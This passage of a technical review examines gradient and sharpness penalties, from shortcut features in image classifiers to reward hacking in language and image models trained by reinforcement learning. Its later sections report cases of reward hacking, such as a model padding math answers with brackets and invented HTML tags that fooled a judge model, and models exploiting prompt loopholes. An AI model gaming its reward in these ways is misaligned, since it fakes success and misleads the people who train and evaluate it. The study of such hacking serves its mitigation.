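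The next table compares the method with others, including some that give more weight to training examples that an earlier or simpler network gets wrong. It shows percent accuracy on reversed colours for ColorMNIST and on the worst group for the other datasets.

| Test | Standard | Best other method | Correlation-weighted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST, no counterexamples | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.3 |
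| CelebA hair colour, no counterexamples | 27.5 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| Waterbirds, no counterexamples | 23.9 | 22.2 | 31.0 |
| CelebA hair colour, pretrained network | 47.2 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| Waterbirds, pretrained network | 72.6 | 86.7 | 87.3 |

The method has its clearest advantage when the training set contains no counterexamples, because methods that rely on misclassified examples then have none to use. Even so, its score of 31.0% on Waterbirds is below the 50% expected from random guessing between the two classes. With a pretrained network and ordinary training data, it did about as well as the best alternative, but those experiments chose the final model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, so they still used information about the shortcut. On tissue slides from new hospitals, it scored 83.3% compared with 81.6% for standard training, a difference within the variation between runs.

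The assumption about correlations can also fail. If one number captured the whole core feature and predicted the label better than the shortcut did, the core feature would receive the stronger penalty. In ColorMNIST, a single number capturing the digit's class would have a correlation of 0.5 with the label, compared with 0.8 for one capturing colour, so the penalty on colour would be only 2.6 times as strong as the penalty on class. The method gets a sharper contrast because shape is spread over many numbers that each correlate weakly with the label. The encoder must also separate the properties. When it mixed them, accuracy on reversed colours fell back to about 10%.

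### Searching for rules that nobody has named

Suppressing a known shortcut leaves open what the network will use instead, which may be another shortcut that nobody has marked. Another approach is to produce several networks that rely on different features and choose among them afterwards.

Ross and colleagues train a network without masks, mark every input value whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one, and train a new network with those values masked. They repeat the process, adding to the mask each time. On the coloured pictures, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had no good rule left and performed no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but some later networks started to use the grey patches again.

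Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, found that training networks in sequence worked less well on larger images, because each new network tended to use another pixel of the same digit. They instead train many classifiers together and minimize

Σ L_i + λ·Σ ∇f_i · ∇f_j,

where L_i is the loss of classifier i and the second sum runs over all pairs of classifiers and all training examples. In the linear example, two copies of the smoothest solution, (0.1, 0.3), have a dot product of 0.1. The solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1/3) have a dot product of zero, so the penalty favours a pair that uses different features, even though both members are steeper.

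The test used collages of four pictures, and each picture predicted the label. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the best of 32 classifiers when only one picture in the collage was informative. Guessing gives 50%.

| Training | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| Untargeted Jacobian penalty | 98.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 |
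| Penalty on aligned gradients | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

The untargeted penalty left all 32 classifiers dependent on the digit, while penalizing similar gradients across classifiers produced some that used each of the other pictures. The two penalties performed nearly the same on photographs of people's activities, where the backgrounds in the training images were misleading. The best classifier reached 67.1% accuracy with the penalty on similar gradients and 67.0% with the untargeted one, compared with 64.9% for standard training. An untargeted penalty can therefore help when the cues it favors happen to suit the task.

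All these figures are for the best classifier in each group, which Teney and colleagues picked using the test data. In practice, a user would have to choose without those data, and the training labels can't help because every classifier fits them. The user could instead test the classifiers on a few examples that break the correlation or have an expert inspect the gradients.

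## Do penalties on weight gradients change features too?

Penalties on the weight gradient favor flat solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly change the loss. Flat solutions attracted interest because they often do better on new data. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the best-known method for finding them, has no term for input sensitivity, but it can still make a network smoother in its inputs and change the features the network represents.

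### How sharpness-aware minimization works

Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the weights θ. At each training step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ uphill along g, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

θ̃ = θ + ρ·g/‖g‖
θ ← θ − η·∇L(θ̃),

where η is the step size. Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced the method in 2020. It resembles adversarial training with the perturbation applied to the weights, and it needs two gradient computations per step where standard training needs one.

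Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, use a first-order expansion to show that SAM acts like a penalty:

∇L(θ̃) ≈ ∇L(θ) + ρ·H·g/‖g‖ = ∇( L + ρ·‖∇L‖ ),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. SAM therefore approximately minimizes the loss plus ρ times the length of the weight gradient. Rearranging the expansion gives a finite-difference estimate of the penalty's own gradient:

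∇‖∇L‖ ≈ ( ∇L(θ̃) − ∇L(θ) ) / ρ.

A weight-gradient penalty of any strength λ therefore needs only two ordinary gradients and no second derivatives. Training follows

(1 − λ/ρ)·∇L(θ) + (λ/ρ)·∇L(θ̃),

which is SAM when λ = ρ. Suppose a network has one weight and the loss is 5θ². At θ = 0.1 the slope is 1, and a distance of 0.01 further uphill it is 1.1, so the estimate is 0.1/0.01 = 10. For the flatter loss 0.5θ², the estimate is 1. The penalty pushes ten times as hard in the valley that is ten times as sharp. Researchers also use weight-gradient penalties in reinforcement learning.

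### From flat weights to smooth functions

As explained earlier, a small weight gradient can imply a small input gradient, because the first layer multiplies weights and inputs together. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use this to connect flatness with smoothness. They start from the bound

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) · ‖∇f with respect to W₁‖,

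where W₁ holds the first layer's weights and ‖W₁‖ is its spectral norm. If the network fits every training example exactly and the loss is half the average squared error, the total curvature of the loss over all weight directions equals the average squared weight gradient of the output. The average squared input gradient is then at most

‖W₁‖² / (smallest ‖x‖²) · (total curvature).

The argument extends to inputs near the training examples. Changing x to x + δ has the same effect as adding W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖² to the first-layer weights W₁, and this added term has norm at most ‖W₁‖·‖δ‖/‖x‖. So if small changes to the weights hardly affect the output, neither do small changes to the input.

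The bound is useful only if ‖W₁‖ stays moderate and the inputs are not close to zero. Ma and Ying measured ‖W₁‖ in a network trained on pictures of clothing and found that it rose from 1.03 to 2.27, then levelled off. In that network and a larger one trained on CIFAR-10, weight gradients and input gradients were strongly correlated across solutions reached with different learning rates and batch sizes. Dherin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an explicit weight-gradient penalty and found that stronger penalties lowered its geometric complexity, the average squared size of its input Jacobian.

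A smooth function can have sharp weights, so the link does not work in reverse. Take the network a·ReLU(b·x) at x = 1. With a = b = 1, the slope in x is 1 and the squared weight gradient is a² + b² = 2. With a = 0.1 and b = 10, the network computes the same function, but its squared weight gradient is about 100. Penalizing the weight gradient could reduce this to 2 without changing any output. Ma and Ying argue that gradient descent rarely reaches solutions like this, since it keeps the sizes of neighboring layers in balance.

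Language models are a more practical exception. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) finds that SAM is ineffective for language modeling. The loss gradient depends on the errors in the predicted probabilities and the weight gradients of the logits, so training can reduce sharpness by manipulating the logits without making the network's function simpler. Two modified versions of SAM restored its benefits at several model sizes.

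*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that SAM often ended in sharper regions than standard training by three measures, yet the resulting networks performed better. Flatness therefore can't fully explain what SAM does.

### Better versions of both features

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, examine how SAM changes individual training steps rather than focusing on flatness. They argue that it holds back features the network has already learned well, which gives the network a chance to learn harder ones.

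They tested this on four datasets in which two features both predict the label. Two of these were Waterbirds and CelebA, where hair color correlates with gender. The third paired handwritten digits with photographs of airplanes or cars, and the fourth paired them with items of clothing. After training, they fitted a new last layer to predict each feature separately, using data balanced so that the two features were unrelated. The table gives the error in percent, averaged over four runs. The "harder" feature in each pair has the higher error after standard training.

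| Dataset | Feature | Standard | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair color | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| CelebA | Gender (harder) | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | Bird | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| Waterbirds | Background (harder) | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| Digit and photograph | Digit | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Digit and photograph | Airplane or car (harder) | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| Digit and clothing | Digit | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Digit and clothing | Clothing (harder) | 11.6 | 10.5 |

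Every network got a new last layer, so the differences must come from SAM changing the features in the earlier layers. Some of the differences are uncertain, because the error for the Waterbirds background varied by about 2 points between SAM runs, and the error for the digit paired with clothing varied by about 4 points between standard runs. SAM also had an extra setting, ρ, to tune.

Only some of the results in the table fit the claim about harder features. On Waterbirds and on the digits paired with clothing, the easier feature improved more. SAM didn't favor core features over spurious ones either. It also made gender easier to decode in CelebA, where the label is hair color, and background easier to decode in Waterbirds, where the label is bird type. Springer and colleagues measured how well the networks represented each feature, not how much the original last layer relied on it, so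 their results don't show that SAM makes a network rely less on backgrounds.

A richer set of features is still useful when designers can retrain the last layer for a new setting. Springer and colleagues trained networks on several image styles, such as photographs and sketches, then fitted a new last layer to a style left out of training. With SAM, accuracy on cartoons rose from 89.7% to 92.1%, and they report improvements on all three image collections they tried.

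### How SAM holds a feature back

To explain the effect, Springer and colleagues built a task with four inputs. The first two form an easy feature that a straight line can separate. The other two place the classes on intertwined spirals, which get harder to separate as they wind more tightly. Each feature predicts the label perfectly. The network processes them separately and outputs

v_easy·Φ_easy + v_hard·Φ_hard,

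where Φ_easy and Φ_hard are the learned features. In this experiment, SAM perturbed only the last-layer weights v, though training still updated every layer. Standard training and SAM both learned to predict the label perfectly, but standard training learned the spiral poorly. SAM learned it well, and larger values of ρ helped more.

With logistic loss, the earlier layers receive an update from each example that is the product of two factors:

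σ(−y·score) · ( v_easy·∇Φ_easy + v_hard·∇Φ_hard ),

where σ is the logistic function and y is the label, +1 or −1. The first factor is the example's importance, which is near zero once the network classifies it confidently. The second determines how strongly the update acts on each feature.

Suppose v_easy = 2, v_hard = 0.5, and the network has not yet learned the spiral, so Φ_hard is zero. The easy feature gives a clear example an output of 2 in the right direction and a borderline example an output of 0.5. With ρ = 1, moving uphill weakens the only feature that currently helps, so v_easy falls to 1 and v_hard stays the same.

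| Quantity | Standard | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on easy feature | 2 | 1 |
| Weight on hard feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Importance of clear example | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| Importance of borderline example | 0.269 | 0.378 |

The borderline example counts 15 times as much as the clear one under standard training but about three times as much under SAM, so the network can learn the spiral feature from more of the data. SAM also halves the strength of updates to the easy feature relative to the hard one.

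Springer and colleagues then imposed each effect separately during standard training. Each reduced the error on the spiral task, and together they matched SAM. On CelebA and Waterbirds, SAM also evened out the importance of examples and gave more weight to those that the harder feature fitted badly. Springer and colleagues could not check the effect on update strength in these datasets, because SAM perturbs every layer and real networks don't separate the two features. In the spiral task, the benefit shrank when training used very large batches.

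### Fewer directions in the features

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SAM usually reduced the rank of a layer's features, which they define as the number of principal components needed to capture 99% of the variation across examples. At the middle layer of an image transformer trained on ImageNet, the rank was 412 with standard training and 346 with SAM. SAM also reduced the rank in ResNets and in models that match images with text, although one network had a higher rank with SAM at one measured layer.

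They explain the effect in a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ a_j·ReLU(w_j·x).

The derivative of the output with respect to a_j is the activation ReLU(w_j·x), so large activations make the weight gradient large. SAM's penalty therefore pushes down the input to each active unit at every step, most strongly early in training, when the loss is high. Units that aren't needed to fit the data can end up permanently off. In one experiment with 100 hidden units, only 10 were ever active under the strongest version of SAM, and the rank fell from 19 to 4. The weights grew, whereas an ordinary weight penalty would have shrunk them. In transformers, the rank reduction came mainly from the attention layers, so switched-off units are only part of the explanation.

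Low rank does not seem to cause SAM's better accuracy. As ρ increased, the rank kept falling, but accuracy improved only up to a point. Andriushchenko and colleagues also forced a low rank on an image-text model by narrowing its last layer. Narrowing the layer changed the error in finding the right image or text from 23.3% to 22.7% in one direction and from 22.2% to 22.9% in the other. SAM reduced these errors by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points.

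A layer can have lower rank and still learn the better features that Springer and colleagues found. A linear classifier needs only one direction to decode a feature with two values, such as bird type, so a layer can lose dozens of directions and still represent the bird and the background more clearly. The lost directions may encode details unrelated to the bird type or the background.

### What other penalties do to the gradient

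In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) compare how several penalties affect the updates to a network's first layer. Their data vary much more in one direction than in the others, as photographs might if they differed mainly in brightness. They prove that, for a network with one hidden layer, the gradient often consists mostly of two parts. One depends on the network's current errors, and the other points along the direction in which the data vary most.

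| Method | Part driven by errors | Part along the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | Suppressed | Suppressed |
| Noise added to inputs | Favored | Suppressed |
| "Jacobian" penalty | Suppressed | Favored |

Weak weight decay suppresses neither part. The "Jacobian" here contains the output's derivatives with respect to the first-layer weights, so this is a weight-gradient penalty, unlike the input-Jacobian penalty of Hoffman and colleagues. Bishop showed that small input noise acts like an input-gradient penalty. The two kinds of penalty can therefore change the gradient in opposite ways.

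The weight penalty favors the dominant direction because the penalty on each example is proportional to ‖x‖², and the longest inputs tend to lie far along that direction. Sonthalia and colleagues also saw the predicted changes on real images, but they used a very high noise variance (100) for handwritten digits and a very high penalty strength (100,000) for features of CIFAR-10 images. Their theory describes single training steps, and a larger update along a direction could either increase or decrease how much the network eventually relies on it.

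### Simple features or faint ones?

Researchers disagree about whether SAM strengthens simplicity bias. Chang and Khanna (2025) argue in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* that it does. Gradient descent with step size η can settle in a valley only if the curvature is below 2/η. Under a simplifying assumption, SAM raises the effective curvature from h to h + c·h², where c grows with ρ. For example, with η = 0.15 the limit is 13.3, so gradient descent can stay in a valley of curvature 10. With c = 0.1, the effective curvature of that valley under SAM is 20, so SAM leaves it.

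Their example uses strings of values that are +1 or −1, with the product of the first two as the label. Some networks compute the label from those two values alone, while others also use irrelevant values. Both kinds can have the same total curvature, but the simpler networks are more stable because more examples share each hidden unit, and the theory predicts that SAM widens this advantage. In a small experiment, SAM reduced the number of components needed to capture 90% of the variation in the features from 6.2 to 5.6. But it also halved a measure of how much the examples' curvatures align, whereas the theory predicts that SAM favors solutions with more alignment.

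This result need not conflict with the spiral experiment. The extra values in Chang and Khanna's task carry no information about the label, whereas the spiral predicts it perfectly. SAM could discourage networks from using irrelevant inputs and still help them learn a second useful feature.

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, study features that differ in amplitude instead of complexity. In their two-layer linear network, each input x_j has an effective weight β_j, which is the product of one weight from each layer. When both layers start with the same weights and there is one training example, with amplitudes μ_j, the relative growth rate of β_j under SAM is

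2μ_j · (1 − ρ·μ_j/n),

where n is the length of the output's weight gradient. (They rescale time, which leaves comparisons between features unchanged.) For features of amplitude 1 and 3, with ρ = 1, the rates are as follows.

| Training | Amplitude 1 | Amplitude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| SAM, early (n = 3.5) | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| SAM, later (n = 20) | 1.9 | 5.1 |

SAM's uphill step weakens the larger feature more, so the fainter one grows faster at first. An input-gradient penalty instead favors features with large amplitudes. SAM's effect is temporary in this model, because it ends with the same solution as gradient descent if the loss reaches zero and the weights settle on a direction. The outcome therefore depends on when training stops. If the weights start too small, they shrink to zero and the network learns nothing. A variant of SAM that limits the change to each weight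 separately can settle on the fainter feature permanently.

A preference for faint features might explain the probing results better than a preference for hard ones. As noted earlier, the fainter feature is probably the bird in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA. The error fell more for the bird (3.9 points) than for the background (2.1), and more for gender (5.8) than for hair color (2.2). Nobody has tested this explanation, and the uncertainty in the Waterbirds figures is large.

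Even if this is right, SAM would not be a reliable defence against shortcuts, because the faint feature is the core one in Waterbirds and the spurious one in CelebA. When Moon and colleagues trained an image network on handwritten digits, heat maps mainly highlighted the strokes of the digit after standard training, and highlighted the background more after SAM.

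## Do gradient penalties change the goals of trained agents and language models?

The most direct evidence about goals also comes from weight-gradient penalties, in language models trained by reinforcement learning. Developers use this training to make a model more helpful or accurate, but they can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they train on a proxy reward, which the model may learn to hack. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a weight-gradient penalty reduced hacking in several tests on small language models.

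### Training on an imperfect reward

The model receives a prompt and writes a response, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The reward may come from a fixed rule, such as whether a final answer is correct, or from another language model acting as a judge. It may also come from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. A reward model gives each response a score R and predicts that people will prefer response a to response b with probability

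σ(R(a) − R(b)),

where σ is the logistic function. The Bradley-Terry loss measures how badly these predictions fit people's actual choices.

The reward model usually learns from people's comparisons of responses that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. As training changes the language model, its responses become less like these, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which keeps the language model's response probabilities close to their starting values. This limits reward hacking, but it also limits how much the language model can learn.

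Ackermann and colleagues instead want to let the model move far from its starting point, as long as it stays where the proxy reward is accurate. Penalizing the Bradley-Terry loss directly would require new human comparisons throughout training, so they maximize

J − γ·‖∂J/∂θ‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward and θ stands for the language model's weights. They estimate the penalty's effect with the finite-difference method described earlier. The penalty does not directly limit how sensitive the model is to its prompt, and it leaves the reward model unchanged.

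### From flat weights to accurate rewards

Their argument for using the gradient as a substitute has three steps:

1. The penalty steers training toward flat maxima, where small changes to the weights barely lower the proxy reward.
2. At a flat maximum, small changes to the responses barely lower the proxy reward either, so the model rarely writes two similar responses with very different scores.
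3. If similar responses always have similar true rewards, a large difference between their scores must be an error. A model that rarely produces such pairs avoids these errors.

The second step builds on a 2025 result by Hyun Kyu Lee and Sung Whan Yoon about robots and other agents with continuous actions. It treats a response as a point in a continuous space, drawn from a Gaussian distribution around the model's average output. It also assumes that small weight changes can move this average in every direction, and that the slope of the proxy reward changes gradually. (The proof gives only an upper limit on the size of the region where responses are safe to change, so that region could be very small.)

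The third step assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz, with constant L. Suppose two responses are at most δ apart, so their true rewards differ by at most L·δ, but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. If a fraction P of the pairs that the model writes are like this, and K is larger than L·δ, the Bradley-Terry loss exceeds its lowest possible value by at least

2·(σ(K) − σ(L·δ))²·P.

With K = 3 and L·δ = 0.5, the reward model assigns over 95% probability to one response being better, while people would choose neither response more than 62% of the time. If 10% of pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.02.

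This shows that a sharp proxy reward is inaccurate, but Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not rule out regions where the reward is flat and wrong. For example, a reward model that gave every response the same score would be flat everywhere and useless. The theory also doesn't strictly apply to text, which is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance between responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, perhaps using the model's internal representations.

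### Evidence from small language models

They first checked whether gradients track accuracy on a task of summarizing Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. Every 200 steps, they reset the KL penalty so that it kept the model close to its current state instead of its original one. After each reset, the gradient rose sharply and then shrank. As it shrank, the Bradley-Terry loss and the sharpness of the reward also fell. For a one-billion-parameter model, the resets raised the share of summaries preferred to a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1%. They also helped two of the other three models. Weakening the KL penalty without resetting it did not work as well.

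They then tested the explicit penalty on AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions. The table shows the percentage of the trained model's responses that GPT-4.1 Nano chose over a reference response.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
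| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Weight-gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The weight-gradient penalty beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points in all three repeats of the whole procedure at the middle size. Resets beat both penalties only in the repeat with the most accurate reward model. GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the preferences that trained the reward models, so these results measure agreement with another language model, not with people.

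The effect was largest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward for correctness came either from a rule or from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model, which was given the correct solution and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems answered correctly.

| Training | Rule, 0.5 billion | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
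|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Weight-gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the larger model was far less accurate after training than before. In runs with the smaller model, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, and the model filled its answers with brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge wrongly scored highly. The weight gradient grew as this hacking began. With the weight-gradient penalty, the larger model's accuracy came within about five points of what it reached with the rule and no penalty.

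The comparison with the KL penalty is less certain. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty for the math problems. They tried a second learning rate with the weight-gradient penalty and with no penalty, but not with the KL penalty. Training with the weight-gradient penalty worked better at the higher rate. The results for the larger model also come from single runs.

The rule-based reward gave points for formatting as well as correctness. Without a penalty, the 0.5-billion-parameter model earned slightly more of the formatting points but got fewer answers right. Ackermann and colleagues describe this as a kind of reward hacking, even though neither part of the reward can be hacked on its own.

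They also interpret a result on MATH, a harder set of problems, as hacking in which the model focuses on easy questions. Between steps 250 and 1,000, training without a penalty raised accuracy on the easiest of five difficulty groups from 87.0% to 87.9% and lowered it on the hardest from 15.2% to 14.3%. With the weight-gradient penalty, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. But without a penalty, accuracy fell in four of the five groups, which looks more like overfitting or unstable training than a successful hack.

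On the summarization task, a strong weight-gradient penalty made the reward model more accurate on the language model's responses than it had been before training, which neither the KL penalty nor resets did. This supports the idea that the penalty leads the model to regions where the reward is reliable. However, the method estimates its second gradient from responses written before the weights were perturbed. Writing new responses would follow the theory more closely, but the best result from doing so was 53.0%, compared with 58.4% for reusing the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to noisier gradients. Both results are below the 62.2% that the same model reached with an ordinary KL penalty, although those runs may not be directly comparable.

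### A loophole that the penalty only delayed

An independent test gave a less favorable result. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on math problems whose prompts contained a loophole, then measured the true reward on problems without it.

| Training | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
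|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Weight-gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Updates limited to one trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |

Both methods that favor flat weights delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. Deng and colleagues argue that such methods limit the size of updates but do not keep them directed toward the intended task. Their own method first trains the model briefly on clean, supervised examples and records the main directions in which each layer's weights change. During reinforcement learning, it allows only updates along those directions.

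This is a preliminary workshop study, and its comparison favors the new method because that method had clean examples to learn from. Deng and colleagues also don't report tuning the strength of the weight-gradient penalty, so a stronger one might have lasted longer. The conference listing for Ackermann's work still has an earlier title, *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The final title replaces "Prevents" with "Mitigates", which fits Deng's results better.

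A penalty might only delay reward hacking because of how these models learn. Training compares the reward for each response with the average reward for other responses to the same prompt. Once every response uses a loophole and earns full reward, the rewards no longer differ, so the weight gradient is zero and the penalty no longer pushes the model away from the loophole. A fully hacked model can therefore be at a flat maximum. Ackermann and colleagues warn that where such maxima exist, their penalty could even cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this in their own experiments.

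### Sharp reward models for images

An image generator's reward model takes a picture as input, so researchers can measure the model's input sensitivity directly. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack. Their generators follow the reward model's input gradient during training, much as an attacker follows a classifier's, so they can learn to make small changes that raise the score without improving the picture.

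They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 using HPSv2, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer. To measure sharpness, they calculated how far the HPSv2 score fell when they changed each picture slightly in the direction that lowered it most. During fine-tuning, sharpness correlated at −0.802 with the scores from one independent preference model and at −0.669 with those from another. All these quantities change during training, so the correlations don't show that sharpness caused the lower scores.

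Their remedy replaces the reward r(x) with the lowest reward near the picture x. To first order, this is

r(x) − ρ·‖∇r(x)‖,

where ρ is the size of the allowed change. This is a sensitivity penalty on the reward, although the reward model itself stays fixed. Suppose one picture scores 8 where the reward has a slope of 30, and another scores 7.5 where the slope is 5. With ρ = 0.1, their flattened rewards are 5 and 7, so training now favors the second picture. Kim and Sim also perturb the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the reward, as in sharpness-aware minimization. Each kind of perturbation helped alone, and the combination worked best.

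The table shows the largest improvement, which came with a fine-tuning method called AlignProp. HPSv2.1 is a version of the model that supplied the training reward, while PickScore and ImageReward are the independent models.

| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

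Ordinary fine-tuning raised the HPSv2.1 score while PickScore fell, which suggests mild hacking. With the flattened reward, all three scores improved. But the HPSv2.1 score also rose about six times as much as it did with ordinary fine-tuning, so flattening seems to have made training more effective in general as well as less prone to hacking. Improvements were smaller for methods that already worked well. In a study with 17 people, participants preferred the new pictures in 57% to 65% of comparisons for visual quality and 57% to 68% for match to the prompt. Kim and Sim call the study too small for firm conclusions.

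In imitation learning, an agent can infer a reward from demonstrations and then learn to maximize it. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) finds that smoothing the learned reward, by penalizing its input gradient, is crucial for keeping the agent's estimates of future reward stable. Stable estimates help the agent learn, but they don't show that the inferred reward is the one the demonstrators intended.

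### Are exploits narrow?

The argument that smoothness favors intended goals depends on exploits being narrow and brittle. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp maxima, and Kim and Sim hold the same view about images. If they are right, a small change should usually break a hacked response, while a good response should stay good.

An exploit can also be narrow in the sense that it works on few prompts. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small transformer on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, an average of 12.8% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem.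 When the same wrong answer worked on all 64, the share was 16.0% after training, with large differences between runs, and at a higher learning rate the share rose by 60 percentage points.

This happens because all the problems share the same weights. A wrong answer that earns a reward on one problem is penalized on others, and those penalties also make it less likely on the first problem. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that accepted the wrong answer no longer mattered. Ordinary training can therefore suppress exploits that rarely work, without any smoothness penalty, although at the highest learning rates it amplified even those exploits.

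An exploit can be narrow in one sense and broad in the other. The brackets and tags that fooled Ackermann's judge presumably worked on many questions, but slightly different formatting might have failed. A loophole that works on every prompt and with many wordings would be broad in both senses, and neither flatness nor shared weights would disfavor it.

Researchers have a more general theory for some other penalties. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) proves that for a broad class of regularized objectives, including those that reward an agent for acting randomly, the best policy is also the best response to a worst-case reward. This robustness protects the intended goal only if the worst case includes the proxy's errors. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) investigates a previously observed connection between randomness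 and flat minima.

### When the unintended goal is smoother

No published experiment appears to test whether a sensitivity penalty changes how often agents misgeneralize goals, as they did in CoinRun. Researchers have smoothed agents mainly to improve control or speed up learning. For example, *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics* (2026) applies a gradient penalty to an agent's model of how its world changes. It cites work on Lipschitz limits for walking humanoid robots and on reducing rapid oscillations in control.

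A simple version of CoinRun shows how an input-gradient penalty could favor the wrong goal. Suppose the agent sees only the coin's position c, which is +1 on the right and −1 on the left. It moves with speed w·c + b, where a positive speed means moving right, and the ideal speed is c. The coin is on the right in 99% of training levels. Minimizing the average squared error in speed plus λ·w² gives

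w = 0.0396/(0.0396 + λ) and b = 0.98·(1 − w).

| λ | Speed when coin is on the right | Speed when coin is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

When λ is above about 0.04, the agent moves right even if the coin is on the left. Always moving right is the smoothest possible rule because it ignores the coin, whereas an agent that finds the coin must respond to its position. The penalty therefore changes the agent's goal in this example, although behavior hardly changes in 99% of levels. The same penalty would have helped if the designers had wanted the agent to move right and ignore the coin.

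Real agents' goals also depend on which features are easiest to notice. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, then gave them choices between two objects. The agents' preferences were mostly consistent, and shape usually influenced them more than color. Goals learned early in training persisted after the agents learned new ones. An input-gradient penalty might strengthen the preference for features that change many pixels, as it can in classifiers, but Brown and Young did not vary any sensitivity penalty.

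### Sharp distinctions and new situations

Some intended goals require sharp distinctions. A math solution that ends in 72 may be correct, while an almost identical one that ends in 73 is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward for a math problem may therefore not be Lipschitz. Their penalty still improved accuracy with a rule-based reward, so a weight-gradient penalty is not necessarily harmful when the true reward is sharp. Limiting a model's sensitivity to its prompt could do more harm, since a single word such as "not" can reverse the right response.

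A penalty during training also gives little information about situations that training did not cover. Ackermann's penalty is computed from the model's responses to training prompts, so it can't reflect an exploit that the model has not yet tried. In goal misgeneralization, the training reward is correct, so the penalty has no error to avoid. Weights in a flat region of the loss can make a network's behavior change slowly near its training inputs, but moving a coin to the other end of a level is a large change to the input.

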